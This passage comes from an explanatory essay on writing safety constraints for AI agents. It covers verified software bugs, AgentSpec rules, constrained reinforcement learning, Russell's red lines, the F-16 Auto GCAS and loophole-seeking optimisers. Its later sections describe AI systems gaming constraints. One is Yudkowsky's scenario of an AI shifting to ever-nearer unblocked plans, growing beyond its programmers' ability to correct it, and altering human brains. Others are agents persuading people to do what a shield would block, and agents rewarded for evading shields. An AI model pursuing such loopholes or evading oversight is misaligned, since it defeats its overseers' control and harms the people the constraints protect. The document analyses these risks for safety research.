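In all these cases engineers relied mainly on testing. For software with a mathematical proof, the best evidence comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The researchers examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof that its core followed its specification. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs.

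| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Unverified code linking them to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A test asserted something that was always true |

The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, even though they spent more than eight months looking. When they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, they found 12. Most of the bugs in the verified systems came from false assumptions about networks, disks and memory. In a shield, these would be errors in the environment model. With a perfect model, only the two specification bugs and the three bugs in the tools would remain.

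One of the specification bugs concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server may receive "add 1 to the counter" twice. IronFleet's code recognised such duplicates and carried out the request once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, so a bank that relied on the proof could have processed the same payment twice.

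IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug. They had known about the omission, and they understood "linearizability", the property they had promised, not to cover duplicates. They added a comment to explain this. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most applications expect each request to run exactly once. The two sides agreed on what the specification required but not on what it should require, which a proof can't settle.

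Two bugs out of 16 is a much smaller share than you might expect from the spacecraft studies, but three research prototypes are a small sample, and neither bug caused the existing software to give wrong results. The systems also implement protocols that others had already defined carefully, while someone writing the first safety rule for a new kind of agent has no such definition to start from.

### Rules for agents that use tools

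Agents based on language models now move money, run commands and control robots, and researchers have designed languages in which users can write rules for them. In one such language, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The payment goes through if Bob is the user's son, but the agent has to ask first if he is a new colleague.

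A rule might require an agent to ask for confirmation before paying anyone outside the user's family. This rule is easy to read, and its limits are easy to find. It uses "family member" as a proxy for "someone the user wants to pay", so the agent must ask every time it pays the landlord but could send the user's entire savings to their son without asking. A second rule could cap the amount, but someone would have to choose the cap.

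An AgentSpec rule can respond in four ways: ask the user, stop, carry out a predefined action, or have a language model assess the situation and choose what to do next. The last isn't strictly a hard constraint, because a language model makes the final decision. The rules also don't need a model of the environment. They check events and conditions as the agent acts, so unless the rule writer has worked out an action's later consequences, they can miss dangers that a computed shield would catch.

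Wang and colleagues tested their own rules and had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 language model, write others from a few examples or none.

| Setting | The researchers' rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that run code | Stopped over 90% of unsafe executions | Identified 87.26% of risky code |
| Robots doing household tasks | Eliminated all hazardous actions | Caught 70.96% of hazards |
| Self-driving cars | Prevented lawbreaking in every scenario | Prevented it in 5 of 8 scenarios |

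For the robots, o1's rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision is the share of blocked cases that really were hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous cases that the rules blocked. In terms of the sets H and F,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap H|}{|F|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap H|}{|H|}$$

Out of 1,000 hazards, such rules would block about 710 and miss 290, while wrongly blocking about 33 harmless cases. They were far more often too narrow than too broad. Overly narrow rules are more dangerous and harder to notice in use, because a wrongly blocked action annoys someone immediately, while a missing rule has no effect until the hazard occurs.

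Newer models would probably write better rules than o1 did. The researchers' perfect score with the robots covers ten known categories of hazard and is weaker evidence about hazards outside them. Calculating precision and recall also requires someone to label which cases are hazardous, so the scores measure agreement with the human specification of harm built into the benchmark.

### When proofs become cheap

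The difference between following a specification and having the right one matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had taken experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

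Claude's proofs cover 239 starting points for tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They guarantee that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB on a modelled processor and operating system. Programmers had already written tests for the libraries called "fuzz tests", which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof.

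The fuzz tests already required that the program not crash, which is sensible for almost any library, so hardly anyone had to write a new specification. But an image library that turned every photograph upside down could fully meet that requirement. To prove that the library produces the right picture, someone has to define the right picture. In another part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression algorithm conforms to its published standard, which supplied the definition of correct behavior.

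*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. The pipeline translates cryptographic code into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Libraries of formal specifications define mathematically what the code must do, and AI provers then find the proofs. Cryptography suits this method because its algorithms have exact mathematical definitions, which a rule like "don't endanger pedestrians" does not yet have.

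In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a small, verified checker rejects every invalid one, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. He expects the difficulty to move to defining the specification, since people still have to ask whether the proved properties are the ones they cared about. He rightly adds that writing a specification is vastly quicker than writing a proof by hand, so the total effort falls a great deal, but no checker rejects a specification for being inadequate.

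Proofs that take little effort can still help people judge a specification, because they make it easy to check what follows from it. An engineer reviewing the A320's conditions could use a prover to check whether the spoilers are always available within two seconds of the first wheel touching the runway. The proof would fail, and the prover could return a counterexample in which one leg is compressed and the other isn't. The engineer would then have to decide whether such landings happen often enough to matter. Although a prover can check any number of such properties, someone has to think of checking what happens when the second leg isn't compressed.

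### Can people find the errors by reading?

Defenders of written rules can reply that people can read, test and argue about even a flawed rule before anyone gets hurt, and the evidence partly supports them.

The errors Lutz studied were serious, and engineers found them before deployment, though later than they would have liked. In the verified systems, outsiders found gaps in the specifications. Fonseca and colleagues also point out that a proof adds redundancy, because verified code can go wrong only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier happens to miss it. A shield offers similar redundancy, unless the agent is searching for whatever the rule misses.

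They also built a tool that tests specifications by making random changes to the code, such as deleting a statement, and running the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. The tool rediscovered the gap about duplicate requests, taking an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. Engineers could test a shield in a similar way, by giving it an agent that misbehaves in a known way and checking whether the rule stops it.

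But the developers have to tell the tool which functions to damage, and it didn't catch the assertion that was always true. People who read the specification can also miss faults. Fonseca and colleagues, specialists who were looking for faults, admit that it wasn't obvious to them at first that IronFleet's specification left out duplicates.

Ordinary use may not reveal an error either. The A320 that crashed in Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights. Prokop observes that engineers cannot discover what is missing if they test software only against its requirements, or test only the code that exists, and recommends tests with random inputs and abnormal conditions. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that engineers continue to discover requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft into deployment and beyond.

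Written rules make accidents easier to investigate. The Warsaw investigators could state exactly which condition had delayed the braking and recommend a specific change. If a neural network had controlled the braking, they might have had to guess what it had learned to treat as a landing.

Adding reviewers helps less if they all start from the same document. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which several programs written from one specification failed on the same cases far more often than independent programs would have. Prokop concludes that engineers who want independent versions should start from different requirements. Fonseca and colleagues recommend having a specification's tests written by people who didn't write the specification. For the drone, two teams could each write a rule from the owner's description of what might go wrong, and a program could list the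 actions that one rule permits and the other blocks. The owner would decide each of those cases. The list would miss any danger that neither team thought of, such as the parcel falling on a pedestrian.

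## Why prohibitions may be easier to write correctly than goals

An incomplete prohibition still prevents the harms it lists, though a capable optimiser may exploit the ones it omits. A drone forbidden to enter buildings will stay out of them even if its rule doesn't mention falling parcels. An incomplete objective can do more damage, because the agent will sacrifice any amount of what the objective leaves out for a small gain in what it includes. The cleaning robot, for example, dumps dirt because its score has no term for a clean floor.

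*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) argues that "do"s and "don't"s are different things to specify and that separating them helps. The paper was answering the objection that constraints may only move the problem rather than solve it, since designers have to write them as well as the reward, and an error in either can make the agent unsafe.

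### What a prohibition can leave undecided

To choose well among its possible actions, a delivery drone needs an objective that ranks all the outcomes correctly. Its designers have to decide whether a dented parcel delivered on time is better than an intact one an hour late, and how much battery to use for either. The rule "never hit a building" requires none of these decisions, because the designers only have to identify some plainly bad outcomes and can ignore the rest.

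The author can also err on the side of caution. Let S be the set of states that the owner would accept and W the set that the rule permits. The rule keeps the drone out of unacceptable states whenever

$$W \subseteq S$$

so someone who isn't sure whether two metres from a wall is safe can require three. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call such predicates conservative, meaning that they are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

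An objective can fail whether it scores an outcome too high or too low. If a delivery earns too few points, a drone stays at home, and if it earns too many, the drone flies into a storm. Small errors are tolerable, because if the written score of every outcome is within δ of its true value to the owner, the agent's choice is at most 2δ worse than the best outcome. But the scores must be this accurate for every outcome the agent can reach, since a single badly overrated one is enough to make an optimiser choose wrongly.

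A cautious prohibition works only where blocking the action is harmless. The A320's designers guarded against the spoilers opening in the air, and in Warsaw that safeguard delayed braking on the ground.

Prohibitions may also carry over from one task to another. Ray and colleagues argue that a reward for assembling widgets gives little information about how to assemble anything else, while "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They offer this as a conjecture, and it seems right for most factory work, but a first-aid robot may have to strike a choking person between the shoulder blades.

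Violations are easier to recognise than poor performance. If the drone hits a building, the flight log shows it, provided the sensors work. If it scores 70 points, the owner can't tell from the score whether 90 were possible. An agent can also fully comply with a prohibition. Ray and colleagues observe that once safety requirements are met, reducing the measure of unsafe behaviour further usually makes nobody meaningfully safer. Dalrymple and colleagues require every safety specification to be fully satisfiable, at least in principle, to reduce the pressure to keep optimising.

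### Replacing weights with limits

Constraints may also be easier to write because designers don't have to decide how much reward would offset a given harm. Designers often can't compute the right penalty weight in advance, and Ray and colleagues add that even a weight that eventually produces a safe agent doesn't limit the harm the agent does while learning.

If designers state a limit instead, the training program can find the weight. In the Lagrangian method, named after a technique in calculus, the program repeatedly adjusts the penalty λ:

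$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the agent's current average cost, d is the limit and η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The program still uses an exchange rate, but no person has to guess it.

Ray and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments they built for the purpose. Three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") each had three tasks: reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Each pairing of robot and task came in two constrained versions, one with more dangers than the other, for 18 environments in total. The dangers included forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. Agents were allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table gives averages over all 18 environments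 relative to PPO, which here ignored unsafe steps.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, ignoring costs | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian agents came close to the limit without anyone choosing a penalty, but they lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. Some loss was unavoidable, because the other agents earned part of their reward by taking unsafe actions. The four-legged robot did worst, earning almost nothing with the Lagrangian method even though it learned to walk when trained without the limit.

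Later algorithms have done better. In two Safety Gym tasks, the method in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) satisfied its constraint in every episode and earned more reward than an earlier method designed for strict constraints. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the permitted cost to zero and compares its method with ten constrained algorithms, including both Lagrangian ones. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, still separates reward from cost, and its designers wrote constraints on hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground and leaving a permitted area.

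These benchmarks measure how well agents obey constraints, not whether people write the right ones, because they count as harm only what the cost function penalizes. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, the scene contains a vase but the agent incurs no cost for hitting it, so an agent that hits the vase every time can still get a perfect safety score.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing how hard specification is. In it, a video game character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time.

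They first tried the usual method, which is to subtract a weighted penalty each time the agent violates a requirement. They tested seven weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination.

| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
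| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The agent ignored the requirements when the weights were too low and was distracted from the goal when they were too high. An experienced engineer would search more cleverly, but each new requirement multiplies the number of weight combinations by seven.

Roy and colleagues then wrote each requirement as a limit on how often something happens. The cost is 1 at any step where the character stands in lava and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the fraction of time spent in lava, and the limit is 0.01. Designers can choose that number without knowing anything about the reward. They can also reverse a requirement by replacing the cost c with 1 − c. Turning a penalty into a bonus is riskier, because an agent that earns a bonus at every step may put off finishing to collect more.

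Agents given one requirement at a time met it and learned the task. An agent given five at once settled into a trivial behaviour that obeyed them all, and it never learned to reach the goal because it couldn't improve without breaking some rule on the way. Adding a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes solved this, and the agent learned to do the task while meeting all five requirements. The method also worked in a larger world with buildings and uneven ground, using four requirements and up to 50 million training steps.

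The comparison is slightly biased towards limits, because the agents with five requirements trained for 10 million steps and those in the weight search for 3 million. Still, none of the 343 agents in the search succeeded, which is strong evidence that weights are a poor way to state several requirements. But the agent that did nothing useful needed an instruction about what to do as well as its prohibitions, and someone had to define success to write that instruction. Roy's thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reprints the study as part of a wider treatment of specification.

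### Red lines

Russell applies the same reasoning to regulation. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, addressed to a United States Senate forum, Russell (2023) argued that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He conceded that "safe" is too general and ill-defined to serve as the requirement. In his 2024 talk, he added that the word's meaning depends on context and culture, so the line between safe and unsafe behaviour is fuzzy.

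Some behaviours are clearly unacceptable wherever the exact line is drawn. Russell calls prohibitions on these behaviours "red lines". His examples in the statement are self-replication, breaking into other computer systems, divulging classified information and defaming real people, and in the talk he added advising terrorists on biological weapons. He wants red lines to be clear enough for a program to detect violations automatically. He also wants them to be politically defensible, because he expects companies to lobby against them. Developers would have to prove in advance that their system won't cross a red line, with a detector and an off switch as a backup.

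He doesn't present this as a definition of safety. A system that satisfies the requirements can still do harm, and the statement calls them "necessary but not sufficient". He also hopes the requirements will push developers to do more research on making AI predictable and controllable.

A flagrant case of self-replication would be easy to recognise, but a predicate for it is hard to write. One attempt is "the agent never sends a copy of its own files to another computer". This is too narrow, because an agent could change a single parameter or encrypt the files, and what it sent would no longer literally be a copy.

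A broader rule is "the agent never causes a system that behaves like itself to run elsewhere". No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, and someone would have to specify how alike they may be. The rule also stops an engineering assistant from helping its owner start a second server. In the talk, Russell spoke of systems replicating themselves "without permission", and adding that condition would allow the second server. But permission depends on who has authorised what, and a monitor can check that only if someone records it.

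A cautious author could instead cap the data that the agent sends out. If the agent's parameters fill 500 gigabytes and the cap is one gigabyte a day, sending them all takes 500 days. The cap is easy to measure and enforce, although it also prevents the agent from sending large files for good reasons. But the cap depends on neural networks being large, and an explicitly specified agent might be a program of a few pages that would fit in an email.

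A rule against breaking into computers raises the same difficulty about permission. An intruder with a stolen password can send the same data as the password's owner, so inspecting the data alone can't tell them apart. Professional security testers also break into systems, but with the owners' consent. A cautious rule would let the agent connect only to computers on a list. A firewall can enforce this rule, but the agent couldn't browse the web freely.

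Russell's claim that people can define these behaviours "reasonably clearly" therefore holds for the obvious cases. But enforcement needs a predicate that covers all cases, and the workable predicates here are conservative substitutes that give up some usefulness.

### How much a specification tries to cover

Russell also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a family of research programmes. Each combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves, or at least quantifies, how well the AI meets the specification according to the model. In it, Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

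| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | People judge the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | A logical rule in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts |
| 5 | A specification that AI assembles from parts, each of which people have checked |
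| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | A complete account of everything that people might want, in all contexts |

The rules for the water tank and the cart are at level 3. A rule about pedestrians that relies on a neural network to recognise them is at level 4. A rule at level 7 would be at least as hard to write as a perfect objective, so the argument that prohibitions are easier to write applies mainly to the lower levels.

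Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of climbing the scale with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could forbid only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could instead use a measurable proxy for harm, but a proxy that works in normal situations may fail once an AI optimises against it. A specification for a capable planner may therefore have to be very accurate.

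The paper suggests several ways to make specifications easier to write. Designers can specify the behaviour of a whole system even when they can't specify its parts. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a correctly recognised cyclist, but engineers can define the distance that a car must keep from other objects. AI systems could also propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two proposed specifications differ. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests a "rulebook", which ranks rules to determine which one the car follows when they conflict, and a smaller set of core rules for situations the designers didn't plan for.

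The paper also lists narrow specifications that people could write now, such as those for computers that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a particular place or for a limited time. Under the login rule, the target computer enforces part of Russell's red line instead of the agent. A computer can check a password exactly, whereas the agent's monitor would have to determine who was entitled to use the computer. The rule doesn't help if the password has been stolen.

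### A rule that has saved pilots

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor called three times over the radio for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

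Engineers wrote this constraint by hand. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives its three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation, so the system acts only when it has to.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

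The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version, explains why the system's purpose comes last. If the system can't verify its orientation data, it switches itself off, because a recovery based on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground. The 737 MAX's MCAS did not switch itself off when its single sensor failed. Avoiding interference also matters, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them and so lose its protection.

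The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control.

The trigger has to allow for the height that the aircraft loses during the recovery. A simplified calculation for an aircraft diving at angle γ and speed v, which takes t seconds to roll upright and then pulls up at n times the force of gravity g, gives

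$$\Delta h \approx v\,t\,\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1 - \cos\gamma)$$

The first term is the height lost while rolling, and the second is the height lost while pulling up. At 400 knots (about 206 metres per second) in a 45-degree dive, with a two-second roll and n = 5, the terms are about 291 and 317 metres. The recovery must therefore start at least 608 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin.

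Starting the recovery one second earlier would use another 146 metres of height that the pilot might need. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a well-timed recovery as one that uses the strongest permitted manoeuvre and just touches the edge of the safety margin. A computed shield follows the same principle when it does not intervene until full braking is the only safe choice for the cart.

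The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) began work on Auto GCAS in the 1980s and had it fully working by the early 1990s. Shapiro reports that the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data, and that a later review found the analysis had left out the number of hours flown. Tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, and F-16s began carrying the system in 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions.

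Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system had no such crashes in over eight years. Counting a "save" requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious.

### Why this constraint works

Auto GCAS prevents one narrow harm, an aircraft flying into the ground. Nobody disagrees about whether this has happened, and no mission requires it. The risk can be measured because satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position and terrain rarely changes, although a recently built tower may be missing from the map.

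The recovery is also reliable. A fighter has enough thrust to climb out of most dives, so it needs only one manoeuvre. The FAA VAIL Project's versions for slower aircraft, which climb less well, choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left and to the right.

The order of the requirements also depends on having a trained pilot, who is normally flying the aircraft. When the system switches itself off, the aircraft is as safe as it was before the system was installed. An autonomous agent may have nobody to take over, so a shield that stands down whenever it is unsure could leave the agent unguarded when it most needs protection. The pilot also wants to avoid a crash, whereas an agent's objective may reward it for getting past its shield.

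Engineers are still extending the approach to automatic pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to an F-16 test aircraft and says that such supervisors can oversee complex flight controllers as well as people. As with any shield, the supervisor is no harder to check when the controller is more complex, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller.

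Few of Russell's red lines meet all these conditions. Defamation is hard to measure, because a program would have to know whether a statement is false. Breaking into a computer is narrower, and blocking the connection usually prevents it, but whether access counts as a break-in depends on permission. The rule for the DNA synthesiser fits better. The machine can compare an order with a list of known pathogens and refuse to print a match, and refusing seldom hurts anyone. Someone still has to compile the list, which will omit any pathogen that nobody has described.

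### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The synthesiser makes any sequence that isn't on a list of forbidden ones. If it instead made only sequences on a permitted list, nobody could order an unknown pathogen, but researchers also couldn't order the new, harmless sequences that many of them want.

A hypothetical office assistant can take 1,000 different actions, 50 of which are harmful. A reviewer has time to examine 200 of the actions and correctly classifies 30 as harmful and 170 as harmless.

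| Rule | Harmful actions still available | Harmless actions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the 30 known to be harmful | 20 | 0 |
| Permit only the 170 known to be harmless | 0 | 780 |

Both rules use the same review and differ only in how they treat the 800 actions that nobody examined. If an update gives the assistant 100 new actions, the forbidden list allows all of them immediately, while the permitted list allows none until someone has reviewed them. A permitted list is therefore much safer against dangers that its author didn't think of. Neither rule blocks a harmful action that the reviewer mistook for a harmless one.

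A list of permitted actions can block many safe ones. Pérez-Acle's crude list, for example, rejected more than half of the safe five-state machines. Users who are repeatedly refused will ask for more entries, and a broad entry such as "run any program" can make the whole list useless. Actions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. A payment of $10 may be fine, but a thousand of them could empty an account, so the list needs to limit sequences as well as single actions.

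Russell's talk describes an AI with an extremely short list of permitted actions, which he calls a formal oracle. It can only choose the next correct step in a mathematical argument. It can't send messages, move money or copy itself, and Russell expects it would be reasonably easy to prove safe. He also thinks such systems could have enormous economic value, so a very short list need not make an AI useless. But an oracle can't do physical tasks such as delivering a parcel, and a person has to decide what to do with its theorems.

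Designers of agents that act in the world can list what is forbidden for some actions and what is allowed for others. An office assistant could read and draft freely, except for a few forbidden files, but send money only to approved recipients. Reviewers can then focus their limited time on payments, where mistakes are hard to reverse.

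## Why an optimiser finds the gaps in its constraints

The office assistant with a forbidden list can still take 970 actions, 20 of them harmful. If it chose at random, about one choice in fifty would do harm. But if one of the 20 earns more reward than any other allowed action, an optimiser will choose it every time.

Better search makes the same gap more dangerous. Suppose that one permitted plan in 1,000 is a loophole, meaning that it satisfies the rules as written and defeats their purpose, and that loopholes earn more than honest plans. An agent that examines n plans at random and takes the best one ends up with a loophole with probability

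$$1 - 0.999^n$$

which is about 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. The rules are equally good in each case. Real loopholes are probably easier to find than this, because designers usually forbid something when the agent would otherwise do it, so high rewards tend to lie close to whatever the rules exclude.

This is the best reason to think that constraints only move the specification problem. People who couldn't write a correct objective now have to write a correct constraint, and the optimiser exploits errors in both.

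### The argument from law

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls this difficulty the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring about some condition, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing so or from doing "something effectively equivalent". He compares this with tax avoidance, where forbidding one scheme leaves the taxpayer's incentive in place, so the taxpayer looks for another. Russell concludes that the best solution for a potentially misbehaving AI is to make sure it wants to defer to humans, just as the best way to prevent tax avoidance is to make sure the taxpayer wants to pay.

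In *New Book* (2022), the security researcher Bruce Schneier compares the tax code to a computer program that takes facts about someone's income and outputs the amount they owe. In this analogy, loopholes are vulnerabilities, and accountants and tax attorneys are the hackers who exploit them. He defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats a corporation as an optimiser whose reward is profit. Laws are meant to constrain it, and fines reduce the profit from breaking them. The corporation can respond by hiring lawyers to find loopholes, breaking the law where nobody will notice, or trying to influence the law itself.

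Bengio and colleagues also explain why better drafting may not help. A foolproof description of unacceptable behaviour might have to list an exponentially large number of cases. For example, thirty yes-or-no facts that affect whether an action is acceptable can combine in over a billion ways. Any remaining ambiguity may be small, but an AI with more computing power for planning can exploit it further. They add that formally certified systems have the same problem. They would accept imperfect guarantees, as aviation does when it keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours, but nobody can yet quantify AI's risks so precisely.

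The water tank's rule covers infinitely many water levels in one short formula, so a large number of cases does not by itself show that a rule is hard to specify. The number matters for concepts that have no short definition, such as ethical behaviour, the example Bengio and colleagues use.

The comparison with law is also imperfect. A person can break a law and pay the fine, or break it in secret. A shielded agent can do neither, as long as the predicates and the model are correct, because the shield blocks the action. The agent can still use loopholes, and a shield is weaker than a court against those. A judge can consider a law's purpose and rule against someone who followed its wording, but a shield can only apply its constraints as written.

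Lawmakers can close loopholes after someone has used them, though they may be too slow. The essay *can we rely on law* warns that frontier models are exceptionally good at finding legal loopholes and that legal systems are poorly equipped for a faster pace. Its author is still optimistic that legal tools can keep up. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that nobody developed existing law with superintelligent agents in mind.

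*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) assumes that restrictions on very powerful agents will fail by default. One reason is that the environment contains people whom the agent can micro-manage. A shield checks the agent's own actions, so if the agent persuades a warehouse worker to do something the shield would have blocked, the shield can check only their conversation.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

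*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital by AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes what happens when designers exclude an agent's best plan. The agent is likely to choose the next best plan, which is often the most similar one that the exclusion doesn't cover.

He illustrates this with an AI whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the official schedule. It plans to invent a new drug, and they penalise the whole category. It then considers building a separate machine to administer the heroin, paying people to administer it, and running an advertising campaign to make people want it.

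After the last of these patches, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and its programmers believe they have solved the problem. But it keeps improving until they can no longer edit it against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

The programmers in this story use penalties, but hard constraints would lead to the same outcome. Either method removes heroin from the plans worth choosing but doesn't affect the next plan on the list.

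Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for the problem:

- The AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that can find a similar plan when one is blocked.
- The domain is so rich that people can't be sure they have described all the relevant alternatives.
- The AI doesn't have an exact criterion for what people value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe fails the second precondition. Suppose a player's objective penalises playing in the centre. The board has only nine squares, so we can check that no other square is as useful. The centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three and each edge square on two. Forbidding heroin is different, because many other chemicals and tricks have much the same effect.

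Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but it fails the third precondition because a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning. A bad early program might still have a small version of the problem. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board and its programmers forbade that, it might move the queen to the left edge instead.

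An explicitly specified agent with a planner meets the first precondition by design. The planner ranks plans by score and takes the next one if a rule removes the top one. Whether the other two preconditions hold depends on the task. The cart has so few states that an engineer could list them all, and "hits the wall" is as precisely defined as checkmate. An assistant that sends email and spends money works in a far richer domain.

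Yudkowsky argues that an AI may keep finding bad alternatives after several patches because what the patches have in common looks simple only to humans. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated shape. He thinks people are unlikely to convey such a set with one instruction or several patches. He therefore recommends that AI systems choose from approved categories, as with the permitted lists, instead of from everything that nobody has yet forbidden.

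Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied on the same page. He agreed that maximising something while excluding a few bad solutions is "totally doomed", but took this as an argument against the whole design. In his view, people who can't explicitly define what they want shouldn't build a system that maximises an explicit definition. He expected most reasonable researchers to see this and work on other designs, so he didn't expect the nearest unblocked strategy to be a problem in practice. Yudkowsky suggested that their underlying disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will end up maximising something over a rich domain. He expected that they would, and thought Christiano did not.

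Christiano's reply is a serious objection to explicitly specified agents in particular, because they are defined as having an explicit objective. It is much weaker where the objective really can be written down, as with a train timetable or the position of a cart.

### A budget with three items

How much a partial list of constraints helps depends on how its gaps combine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives that leave something out. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, $s_1$ to $s_L$, and would like more of each. Resources are limited, so only some combinations are possible, and each attribute $s_i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The agent's objective increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state $s^*$, then

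$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every attribute } k \text{ that the objective ignores}$$

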